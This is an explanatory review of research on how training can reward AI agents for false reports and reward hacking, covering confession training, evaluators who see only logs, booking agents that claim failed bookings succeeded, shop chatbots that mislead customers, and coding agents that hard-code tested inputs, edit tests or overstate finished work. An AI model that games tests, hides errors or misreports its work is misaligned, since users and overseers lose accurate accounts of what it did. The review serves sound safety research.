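In this artificial experiment, Anthropic told the models that they were in training, gave them a hidden scratchpad for planning, and deliberately rewarded dishonesty in the earlier stages. The 45 cases may not all be attempts to cheat, because a model might edit a reward function when the code looks broken. The result shows that a habit of false reporting can spread to a setting where training never rewarded it, but it gives little idea of how often this would happen in ordinary training.

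### Paying for honesty separately

The simplest remedy is to take the report out of the reward. This stops training from rewarding false reports, but it doesn't reliably preserve honest ones. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle in 20 separate runs. The model had already learned from examples to admit failure, and the reward depended only on solving the puzzle. Solve rates ended up similar across runs (34–49%), but the share of failures the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. It falsely claimed success in 9–28% of failures. The average admission rate was 63%, compared with 68% before training, with ten runs ending above the starting rate and ten below.

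As in the refund example, GRPO also discourages an admission along with the failed attempt that contains it. When Feng and colleagues shielded the admission from this effect in a pilot with three pairs of runs, the admission rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger follow-ups did not show that shielding reliably makes runs more alike.

OpenAI instead rewarded the honest account separately. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model first answers the user. A further message then asks for a "confession", a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A refund agent that had fooled its grader would therefore keep the reward for its answer and could earn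 another by admitting that it issued no refund.

The judge that scores a model's confession may be just as easy to fool as the grader that scores its answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honest confessions might still earn more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Tricking the grader earns more reward on average. When the model confesses, it may again have a 50% chance of getting away with a lie, but it can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check this. If the judge accepts the honest confession more than half the time, honesty earns more. This is the same comparison of b with pr, but p is much higher because admitting a failure is easier than doing the work.

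OpenAI tested the idea by using a weak judge to set both rewards. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. Its answers increasingly fooled the judge, yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

### How far the confessions can be trusted

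OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess it in 4.4% of all its answers. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. For example, if the model had broken instructions in 22% of its answers, it would have left one violation in five unconfessed.

It is also unclear how much of this is greater honesty. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run. The main change was that the model more often said outright that it had failed an objective because of the bad behaviour, instead of saying it was unsure whether the behaviour took place. More thorough reporting would produce the same change. On a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the trained model seemed to do worse, mostly because it admitted submitting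 wrong answers but did not say why.

The argument that honesty is easier also has a gap. A judge can easily check an admission, but a report that nothing went wrong is as hard to check as the original answer. If the model can predict that the judge won't find a flaw, reporting no problems may earn as much as admitting it. The letter-writing test doesn't rule this out for subtler failures, because a miscounted sentence is easy to verify once someone points to it.

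Because the confession and the answer come from the same parameters, training one can also affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) prevents this in one direction. It keeps the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added parameters that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's answers. However, there is some evidence that sharing parameters can help honesty spread. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models that learned to admit factual mistakes later tended to admit hidden objectives under questioning.

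Asking a model for a second report may add little if the model isn't trained to make that report honest. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) showed OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol 100 synthetic agent logs in which a database query never returned its results. The model had to answer a question that depended on the missing results and append a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. In two runs, 71 and 70 of the 100 records declared that nothing was unresolved. In the second run, 30 answers mentioned the missing results, and so did their records. The other 70 answers left them out, and so did their records. Language models judged whether the results were mentioned, and the model was reporting on actions it hadn't taken itself. When Rocchia asked directly whether any query had failed to return, the model answered yes for every log. Barak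 and colleagues expect a similar limit for trained confessions, which may answer the questions developers ask but miss the ones they didn't think of.

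## What happens when the real outcome comes after the episode ends?

Even a grader that ignores the model's report can reward failure, because it scores only what has happened by the time the episode ends. For example, an agent issues a refund, the database records it, and the bank rejects the transfer three days later. A bug fix passes every test and then breaks in production under heavier traffic. A customer buys the laptop a chatbot recommended and finds a month later that it lacks a port she needs.

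Sometimes the agent's log already shows a failure that the grader doesn't see, but in other tasks nobody can know the result before the episode ends. An honest report then has to be hedged, for example "Your refund has gone to the bank and usually arrives within a week." If the grader gives "Your money will arrive on Friday" a higher score, training teaches the agent to claim a certainty it doesn't have.

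### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

A situation is partially observable when whoever gives the feedback sees only some of what matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how this affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of attempts, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The paper's proofs cover anything the evaluator can't see, including events that haven't happened yet.

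Let G be the true value of an attempt, meaning the total reward an evaluator who saw everything would give it. The actual evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file. G<sub>obs</sub> is the average true value of the attempts that could have produced those observations, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. If the same events always produce the same observations, ordinary RLHF with enough comparisons learns G<sub>obs</sub>, not G, up to a constant. Training therefore favours the policy with the highest average G<sub>obs</sub>, written J<sub>obs</sub>, rather than the one with the highest average G, written J.

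The evaluator overestimates an attempt when G<sub>obs</sub> is above G and underestimates it when G<sub>obs</sub> is below G. Lang and colleagues define two failures, both measured against the truly best policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the evaluator overestimates the policy's attempts by more on average, and the policy has a higher J<sub>obs</sub>.
- Overjustification: the evaluator underestimates the policy's attempts by less on average, but the policy has a lower J.

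They proved that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the one that looks best must show at least one of these failures. This follows because J<sub>obs</sub> − J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The difference is larger for the policy that looks best, since it has a higher J<sub>obs</sub> and a lower J than the truly best one. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger or its average underestimate smaller. Neither definition mentions intent, which fits the functional view of deception that Chen and colleagues take.

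### Hiding an error message

In their main example, an agent installs software at a command line and the evaluator reads the log. Installing graphics drivers earns a reward of 1. The agent can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running programs on graphics chips, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure lowers the reward by a further r, which is 1 here.

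Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log shows the drivers but doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried. The evaluator therefore values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| What happened | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
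| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Drivers only, CUDA not attempted | 1 | −2 |

An agent that logs its errors earns 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average, and the evaluator estimates this correctly. An agent that hides them earns only 3.0 on average, but the evaluator estimates 4.5. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors, which is deceptive inflation even though the agent never writes a false sentence.

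A more suspicious evaluator would prevent the agent from learning to hide failures. Hiding a failure looks better than logging it whenever the evaluator, on seeing a silent log, thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r), about 83% here. But too much suspicion can cause overjustification, where the agent makes a bad choice to show that it is hiding nothing. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, stopping looks worth −4.4, while openly attempting the installation is worth −2.5. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that usually fails.

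Evaluators who trust the agent can also reward work it never did. In another example, the agent can install a Python package with a command that logs only errors, so a successful installation produces no output. When the evaluator was 90% confident that no output meant success, the agent learned to skip the installation.

Lang and colleagues confirmed these predictions in small simulated decision problems, not in language models. They also gave the learning algorithm an exact description of what the evaluator sees and believes. With that description, the algorithm found the best policy in three of four settings, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed for the hidden error because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the evaluator's choices how to value the two cases separately.

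Their model leaves out the agent's own messages. They only speculate that an agent might tell people about the results of its actions, for example by assuring an investor that her assets are growing when they aren't. Customer-service agents normally do tell people about the results of their actions.

### The booking that failed out of sight

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers then trained it on those ratings.

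In the booking environment, the user asks for a flight or another booking, and the booking tool returns an error that only the agent can see. The simulated users, also played by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, for instance because of the weather, and to ask for more details as if it had never tried to book. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four kinds of environment, even though the starting model had been through safety training.

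The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking environment this stopped the lies, but honesty still got bad ratings, so the agent learned to steer users away from booking. Mixing in general safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

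These results depend on how the researchers simulated the users. A real traveller might thank an agent for reporting an error promptly. But a model may learn bad behaviour even if only a few users reward it. In a separate environment modelled on therapy, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognise them and behave well with everyone else.

### Customers who rate before they know

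*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a chatbot in a simulated shop. The customer wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but only the chatbot can see the table of each product's features. After the conversation, the customer buys one of three products or nothing. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations to produce the training data.

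The researchers also scored each customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. If the product has the feature, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scores 0.8.

When customers gave feedback right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose throughout training while their real benefit fell. One model, Llama-2-7b, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average benefit of −0.71. Benefit falls below 0 only when a customer buys an item without the feature they asked for, and it can't go below −1, so at least 71% of customers must have bought such an item.

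Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what the trained chatbots claimed about the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, varying only what the chatbot knew about the requested feature. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate feedback and 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't specify the feature, that rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%, and the rate at which the model admitted the feature was unknown fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. A language model classified the claims.

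An unspecified feature is the closest parallel to a future outcome, because nothing in the chatbot's context contradicts its reassurance. Checking the log for contradictions would catch a chatbot that calls a 4K television 8K, but catching one that guesses about an unspecified feature would require checking whether the log supports its claim.

The same experiment suggests that the chatbots hadn't simply become confused. Liang and colleagues estimated what a model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After training, the chatbots often made claims that these probabilities didn't support. Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar gap between answers and internal representations in models that had collapsed into bluffing.

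### Showing raters the consequences first

*RLHS* addresses this with hindsight feedback, in which the customer rates the conversation after learning how the purchase turned out. Making real people live with bad purchases would be slow and ethically awkward, so another model simulates the outcome. If the simulated customer asked for an 8K television but bought a 4K one, the simulation reveals the mismatch before the customer compares the conversations.

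With this change, Llama-2-7b ended with a satisfaction of 0.41 and a benefit of +0.18. Satisfaction was lower, presumably in part because customers learned that some purchases were bad. The type of feedback also affected performance outside the shop. On a question-answering benchmark that measures hallucination, training with immediate feedback lowered Llama-3-8b's accuracy from 0.57 to 0.50, while accuracy after training with hindsight feedback was 0.58.

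Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots already trained on simulated feedback. Each participant rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product met the requirement, and buyers could then keep or return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
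| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, the participants rated the two chatbots almost the same. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

Simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate to help. An ordinary rater predicts whether the product will be good, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. If another model predicts the outcome without reading the conversation, its prediction may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make it more favorable by being reassuring. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, the benefit was 0.12, still far above −0.71.

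This argument works for shopping because what the chatbot says doesn't change the television. A coding agent, however, writes the fix that succeeds or fails. A simulator has to read that fix to predict whether it will keep working in production, so training could teach the agent to write fixes that look robust to the simulator. Hindsight may therefore help less when the agent does the work than when it gives advice about existing products.

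### What agent training uses in place of real outcomes

Developers who train agents usually replace the real outcome with something they can check by the end of the episode. A state check, like the database comparison in Advani's benchmark, catches an agent that never issued a refund, but it counts a recorded refund as one that arrived. It also misses anything the database doesn't record, such as a promise that the money will come by Friday.

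A mock service is a program that imitates an outside system, such as an airline or a payment provider. It can return errors on demand and costs little to run thousands of times, but it fails only in the ways its builders thought of. If the mock payment provider never rejects a transfer it has already confirmed, an agent that sees the confirmation and promises the money will arrive is always right in training, so training doesn't teach it to distinguish a confirmed transfer from a completed one.

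Simulated users are language models that play the customer. They have only their instructions and what the agent tells them, so the agent can mislead them as it could a real customer, and their feedback doesn't reflect what happens later unless the developer simulates that too. They may also behave unlike people. Williams and colleagues replaced Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user in one of their environments because the smaller model wasn't realistic enough.

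A developer can also reward an agent based on what the listener ends up believing, without waiting for the listener to act. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, applied this to conversations such as one between a house seller and a buyer. After each message, a language model estimates what the buyer now believes about the house, and the score measures how far those beliefs are from the facts. The score can detect misleading omissions as well as lies. Training on it reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models, though that comparison doesn't show how much the training changed a single model. The method needs a list of true facts, so it can't score beliefs about things that aren't yet known, such as whether the roof will leak next winter.

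### The case against waiting

Real outcomes are slow to arrive. If developers waited a week for results after each of the 10,400 steps in DeepSeek's training run, the waiting alone would take 200 years. They could collect outcomes in a few large batches instead, but the model may change so much before the results arrive that the results reflect the behaviour of an earlier version.

Outcomes are also noisy, because a good fix can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent and a bad one can survive by luck. Suppose careful fixes survive 90% of the time and careless ones 60%. If one in five outcomes is recorded wrongly, the measured rates are 74% and 56%. Careful work still gets more reward on average, so the noise doesn't reverse the direction of training, in line with what Rad, Filom and colleagues found for unreliable graders. But a developer needs almost four times as many episodes to measure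 the smaller gap equally well.

Noise in the outcome data is a more serious problem when it depends on what the agent said. A customer who is told that a refund has gone through may never check, so a failed refund goes unrecorded, while a customer who is told that it might not arrive is more likely to check and complain. Outcome data built from complaints would then favour an agent that reassures customers, even when its refunds fail more often.

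Liang and colleagues give an upper bound on the error caused by waiting for only part of the outcome. Suppose γ discounts later steps as it does in Africa and Ting's proof, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. After N steps of hindsight, a comparison between two policies is off by at most γ<sup>N+1</sup>/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, two policies can differ by at most 10 in total. The error is then at most 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 after 10 steps and about 0.4 after 30. The bound shrinks this fast because γ makes late events count for little. A developer who cares about a failure after a month as much as one after a day needs a γ close to 1, and must then wait much longer for the same guarantee.

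Agents can also learn to game later feedback. In another environment that Williams and colleagues built, simulated users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rate the conversation after acting on the advice. The researchers had the users enjoy the experience, which raised their ratings. The chatbot learned to encourage users and leave out the harmful consequences. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it shows why a later reaction isn't always a better guide than an earlier one. A customer's reported satisfaction is easier for an agent to influence than a fact such as whether a television has 8K resolution.

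In the shop, buying nothing scores 0 and a bad purchase scores −1, so even a chatbot scored on factual outcomes could avoid bad scores by discouraging every purchase, much as the booking agent talked users out of their trips. Participants in the human study who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't learn that a suitable product had been available. The chatbot trained on hindsight can't have relied only on discouraging purchases, because its average benefit of 0.43 requires many good purchases.

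Longer training episodes might let the grader score more of the consequences, but they would also give an agent more time to influence the user. Williams and colleagues tried episodes of up to 10 steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with episodes of one or two steps. They attributed this to their weak training method and expect manipulation over long conversations to become more effective as methods improve.

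## What do partial or visible tests teach?

A coding grader can ignore what the agent says, because it can run the agent's code and check the result. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual way to build a coding environment. Developers take a bug report and its fix from a public repository, and give the agent the code as it was before the fix. The grader then runs tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and rewards the agent if its code passes them.

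These tests check only the inputs somebody wrote down. A function that takes two whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million possible inputs, but a typical suite tests only a handful, so a wrong function can easily pass.

Coverage is how much of the request the tests check. Visibility is whether the agent can read the tests, run them while it works or change them. The two are easy to confuse because sparse tests and visible tests can both let wrong code pass, but a thorough suite can be visible and a sparse one can be hidden.

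Partial and visible tests both affect b, the average reward for a bluff, which here is the chance that a broken fix passes. When the tests are hidden, b depends mostly on their coverage. When the agent can run the tests, it can revise a broken fix until it passes, which pushes b towards 1. When it can edit the tests and the grader uses the edited copy, b is close to 1 however thorough the original suite was, and cheating raises the model's average reward on any task it sometimes fails.

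### From a passing test to a false report

Suppose an airline asks a coding agent for a function that calculates refunds. Customers who cancel at least 24 hours before departure get the full fare back, later cancellations get half, and cancellations after departure get nothing. The agent can read three tests: a $686 fare cancelled 48 hours ahead should return 686, a $200 fare cancelled 3 hours ahead should return 100, and a $90 fare cancelled an hour after departure should return 0. It writes this:

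```
def refund(fare, hours_before):
    if fare == 686: return 686
    if fare == 200: return 100
    return 0
```

All three tests pass, but a customer who cancels a $500 ticket a week ahead gets no refund. If the agent's summary reads "Refund calculation now works for all cancellations, and all tests pass", the first half is a fabricated completion claim, because the agent's own code contradicts it.

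The same code would not deceive anybody if its summary were accurate. If the agent wrote "This returns the right amount only for the three tested cases", it would still have hacked the reward, but the airline would know the code's limits. If an agent instead wrote the general rule but typed "more than" 24 hours where it needed "at least", the original summary would be false because of an honest mistake.

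The grader doesn't read any of these summaries, but training can still favour the false one. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts. In four, it writes the correct rule and says it works. In six, it hard-codes the tested fares and says it works. In two, it hard-codes the fares and admits it. In the last four, it tries to write the rule, fails a test and says so. The twelve attempts that pass score 1 and the other four score 0, so the average is 0.75. Each passing attempt is 0.25 above the average, and each failing one is 0.75 below it.

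The ten claims of success gain 2.5 in total, while the six admissions lose 2.5. Attempts that hard-coded the fares earn the same whether they lie about it or admit it, so the push towards saying "it works" comes from the four honest failures.

### How often tests reward wrong fixes

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined data that developers used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers kept attempts whose patches (changes to the code) passed the task's tests. The model learned by imitating these attempts, not through reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which behaviour it learned.

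Rajan ran 873 of the patches alongside the reference fixes. In 19.4% of cases, the patch and the reference fix gave different results on an input described in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different ordering or format. A language model that reviewed them judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be incorrect, and estimates from other model reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled the cases, and the 12 repositories were not a random sample.

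Some wrong fixes look like the refund function. One contained a special case for the exact path that the test checked. Another recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table. A third dropped security checks from a login service and still passed because the tests didn't cover them, which can happen without any knowledge of the tests.

The number of tasks with exploitable tests also depends on the model trying to exploit them. Rajan had models try to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of them, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. If models get better at finding gaps during training, the same test suite could reward bluffing more over time.

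### Features that work only one at a time

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far visible tests can overstate success. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests of individual features. Held-out tests combined those features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test might need all three in one query.

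The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. The 90th percentile of this gap across runs rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so individual tasks departed a good deal from the trend.

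Part of the trend may come from how the benchmark distributes its tests. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, and the long ones average 54 for 45,600, so coverage falls from about ten tests per thousand lines to about one. The result may therefore reflect thin coverage as much as task length, although developers who give agents larger projects may well face the same shortage of tests.

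In the most blatant case, an agent asked to build a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Reinforcement learning would also favor the table if it scored both attempts on those tests.

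Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but couldn't share information, as in a database that scored 100% on visible tests and 35% on held-out ones. "Reward hacking" is a doubtful name for this, because an agent that tried honestly but lacked the skill would produce the same gap. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in more capable models, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as a habit of cheating. The gap does show how wrong a report based only on the visible tests would be.

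Adding tests of combined features to the visible suite had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. More coverage seems to help when the agent could do the work but nothing had prompted it to.

Even a large test suite can leave out a whole kind of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed all of a standard suite of more than 900 test programs and 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests, but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so nearly all the failures were on invalid programs, which a compiler should reject.

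### A working demo and an unused library

Unlike SpecBench, *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a small study at Microsoft, examines what agents say about their work. Two commercial coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to rebuild an interactive data table as a library (code that other programs can reuse), switching from the web framework React to Angular.

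The grader ran 222 tests that clicked and typed in a browser. A library has nothing to click on by itself, so the tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use it. A correct library would pass all 222. Agents with access to the tests could run them as often as they liked, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

Each agent made three attempts in each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library for selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation.

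| Access to the tests | Claude, tests passed | GPT, tests passed | Runs whose demo bypassed the library for at least one function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Could run them, told they were "not the goal" | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Could run them, without that warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. With them, scores were almost perfect, but in seven of the twelve runs the demo implemented some functions itself, and the library either lacked those functions or contained versions that nothing used. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the column-resizing code in two libraries that had each passed all 29 resizing tests. GPT's demo still passed all 29 because it never called the library, while Claude's passed 17.

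The GPT run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it delivered a working library. This is only one run, but it suggests that agents neglected the library because they worked towards the test results, not just because they had access to the tests. The third condition changed several parts of the prompt at once, so the warning may not explain the difference between the last two rows.

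Ma and colleagues say this isn't cheating, because the tests were accurate and the agents couldn't read their code. The problem was that the tests checked how the table behaved, but nothing checked where the code was.

Some final messages then misdescribed the result. One GPT agent announced a finished component library, but it contained no code for managing selection, sorting or resizing. Another listed "standalone table primitives" among its work, but had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library. A third said it had added services for selection, sorting and sizing, which was literally true, but a reader would wrongly assume that the table used them.

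An agent can inflate its report without access to the tests. A Claude agent without access called its implementation "complete and verified", but it passed 165 of the 222 tests. The agent had checked its library with its own tests, which didn't cover the interactive behaviour. Access to the tests changed what the agents left out, but with or without it, the agents reported more than they had checked.

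### Tests that contradict the request

When an agent passes the tests with bad code, it can be hard to tell a shortcut from a mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by altering the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written request. The "one-off" version changes one expected result, for instance from 2 to 3, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that requires a second, incompatible result. No correct solution can pass, so any pass must come from a shortcut. The agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

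On 349 altered SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 altered contest-style programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Agents took four kinds of shortcut: they edited the tests, wrote special cases for the tested inputs, redefined how values were compared for equality, or counted calls so that a function could return different outputs for the same input. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. These models are from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

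When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. When they instead made the tests read-only and restored any altered files before scoring, performance on the original tasks recovered. This worked best for models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing special cases or redefining equality.

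The near-zero rate for hidden tests doesn't show whether the agent would cheat if it had the chance. An agent that can't see that a test expects 3 instead of 2 has almost no way to produce the wrong answer on purpose.

Changing only the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting contest problems from 92% to 1%. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Agents cheated more on the altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, perhaps because even cheating requires some understanding of the code.

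Here too, a model could cheat without reporting falsely. In one example from the conference submission of *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug, found that an altered test was illogical, and reversed the test despite its instructions. It disclosed the change and its reason in its final summary. Claude Opus 4.1 justified code that contradicted the request as "backward compatibility", and another model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented a pretext or misunderstood the task.

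### Flaws that models exploited during training

All the agents in these experiments had already been trained. The best-known account of models exploiting tests during training is OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025). According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, models that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning exploited the code that ran their tests, and the behaviour carried over to other domains. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites the OpenAI paper as evidence that models have tampered with tests in production training, not only in experiments designed to provoke it.

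Developers have reported similar problems more recently. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in early training runs found the answers inside the environment. Some retrieved the original fix from the repository's history, and others copied a finished version of the code from a leftover build folder. The developers removed these files and began restoring protected test files before scoring. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their environments before training and still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One public environment returned the names of its hidden tests as feedback, the same information that Ma and colleagues' agents used to reach 222.

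Editable tests are more likely than leaked fixes to produce false reports. Khalifa and colleagues studied editable tests in a controlled setting, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with the problem and the file that checks the answer. Its reward depends on whether the check passes, and the researchers verify the arithmetic separately.

Eight models trained with GRPO all had write access that let them earn reward by cheating, but only two learned to do it. The other six got better at the actual puzzle. One of the cheaters, a model with 3 billion parameters, ended up cheating on about 60% of problems by changing the target to a number it could reach, without touching the checking file.

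When a model trains on tests it can exploit, it can be hard to keep it from learning to cheat through other training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding environments with exploitable graders, then measured cheating on ImpossibleBench tasks the model hadn't seen. Training the model beforehand to follow rules or values did not prevent the hacking.

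Rajan, however, cites a preregistered experiment that compared GRPO training with and without leaky tests on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and found a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out tests. MBPP solutions are at most a few dozen lines long, and a model may solve such short problems honestly often enough that a shortcut adds little. The result may therefore not carry over to projects as large as those in SpecBench.

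## What does a language-model judge reward?

Developers often use a language-model judge to grade reports, research and other open-ended work. They can't test a literature review or a piece of medical advice by running it, as they can with code, and training produces too many answers for experts to grade. A run on the scale of DeepSeek's needs more than five million grades.

The judge usually works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example rubric for the question of how the pH of water depends on temperature. An answer gets 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that splitting water into ions absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should be given with the measurement temperature. The judge decides yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is the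 points earned divided by the points available. If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer that met only the first two would score 19/23, or about 0.83.

A language-model judge that reads only the answer can reward only how an attempt looks, like the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' analysis. If an agent reads fifteen of forty papers and writes "I reviewed all forty papers", the judge has no basis for scoring it below an agent that read them all.

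Human raters have the same weakness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on a perfect reward, which credited an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every unit test. These models were correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the question-answering task, their explanations were often unconvincing, so raters chose "unsure".

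### How judges rate finished runs

Advani tested five judge models on 295 customer-service runs, split roughly evenly among real successes, false successes and honest failures. Each judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence. The basic prompt included the whole run, with the tools' replies. Other prompts left out the closing message, left out everything the agent wrote, added a checklist or asked for a turn-by-turn review.

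The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false success looks more like a failure to the judge than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, reached 0.640. The same model scored 0.632 when given the true task specification, with the actions the agent should have taken. The two reasoning models never exceeded 0.573.

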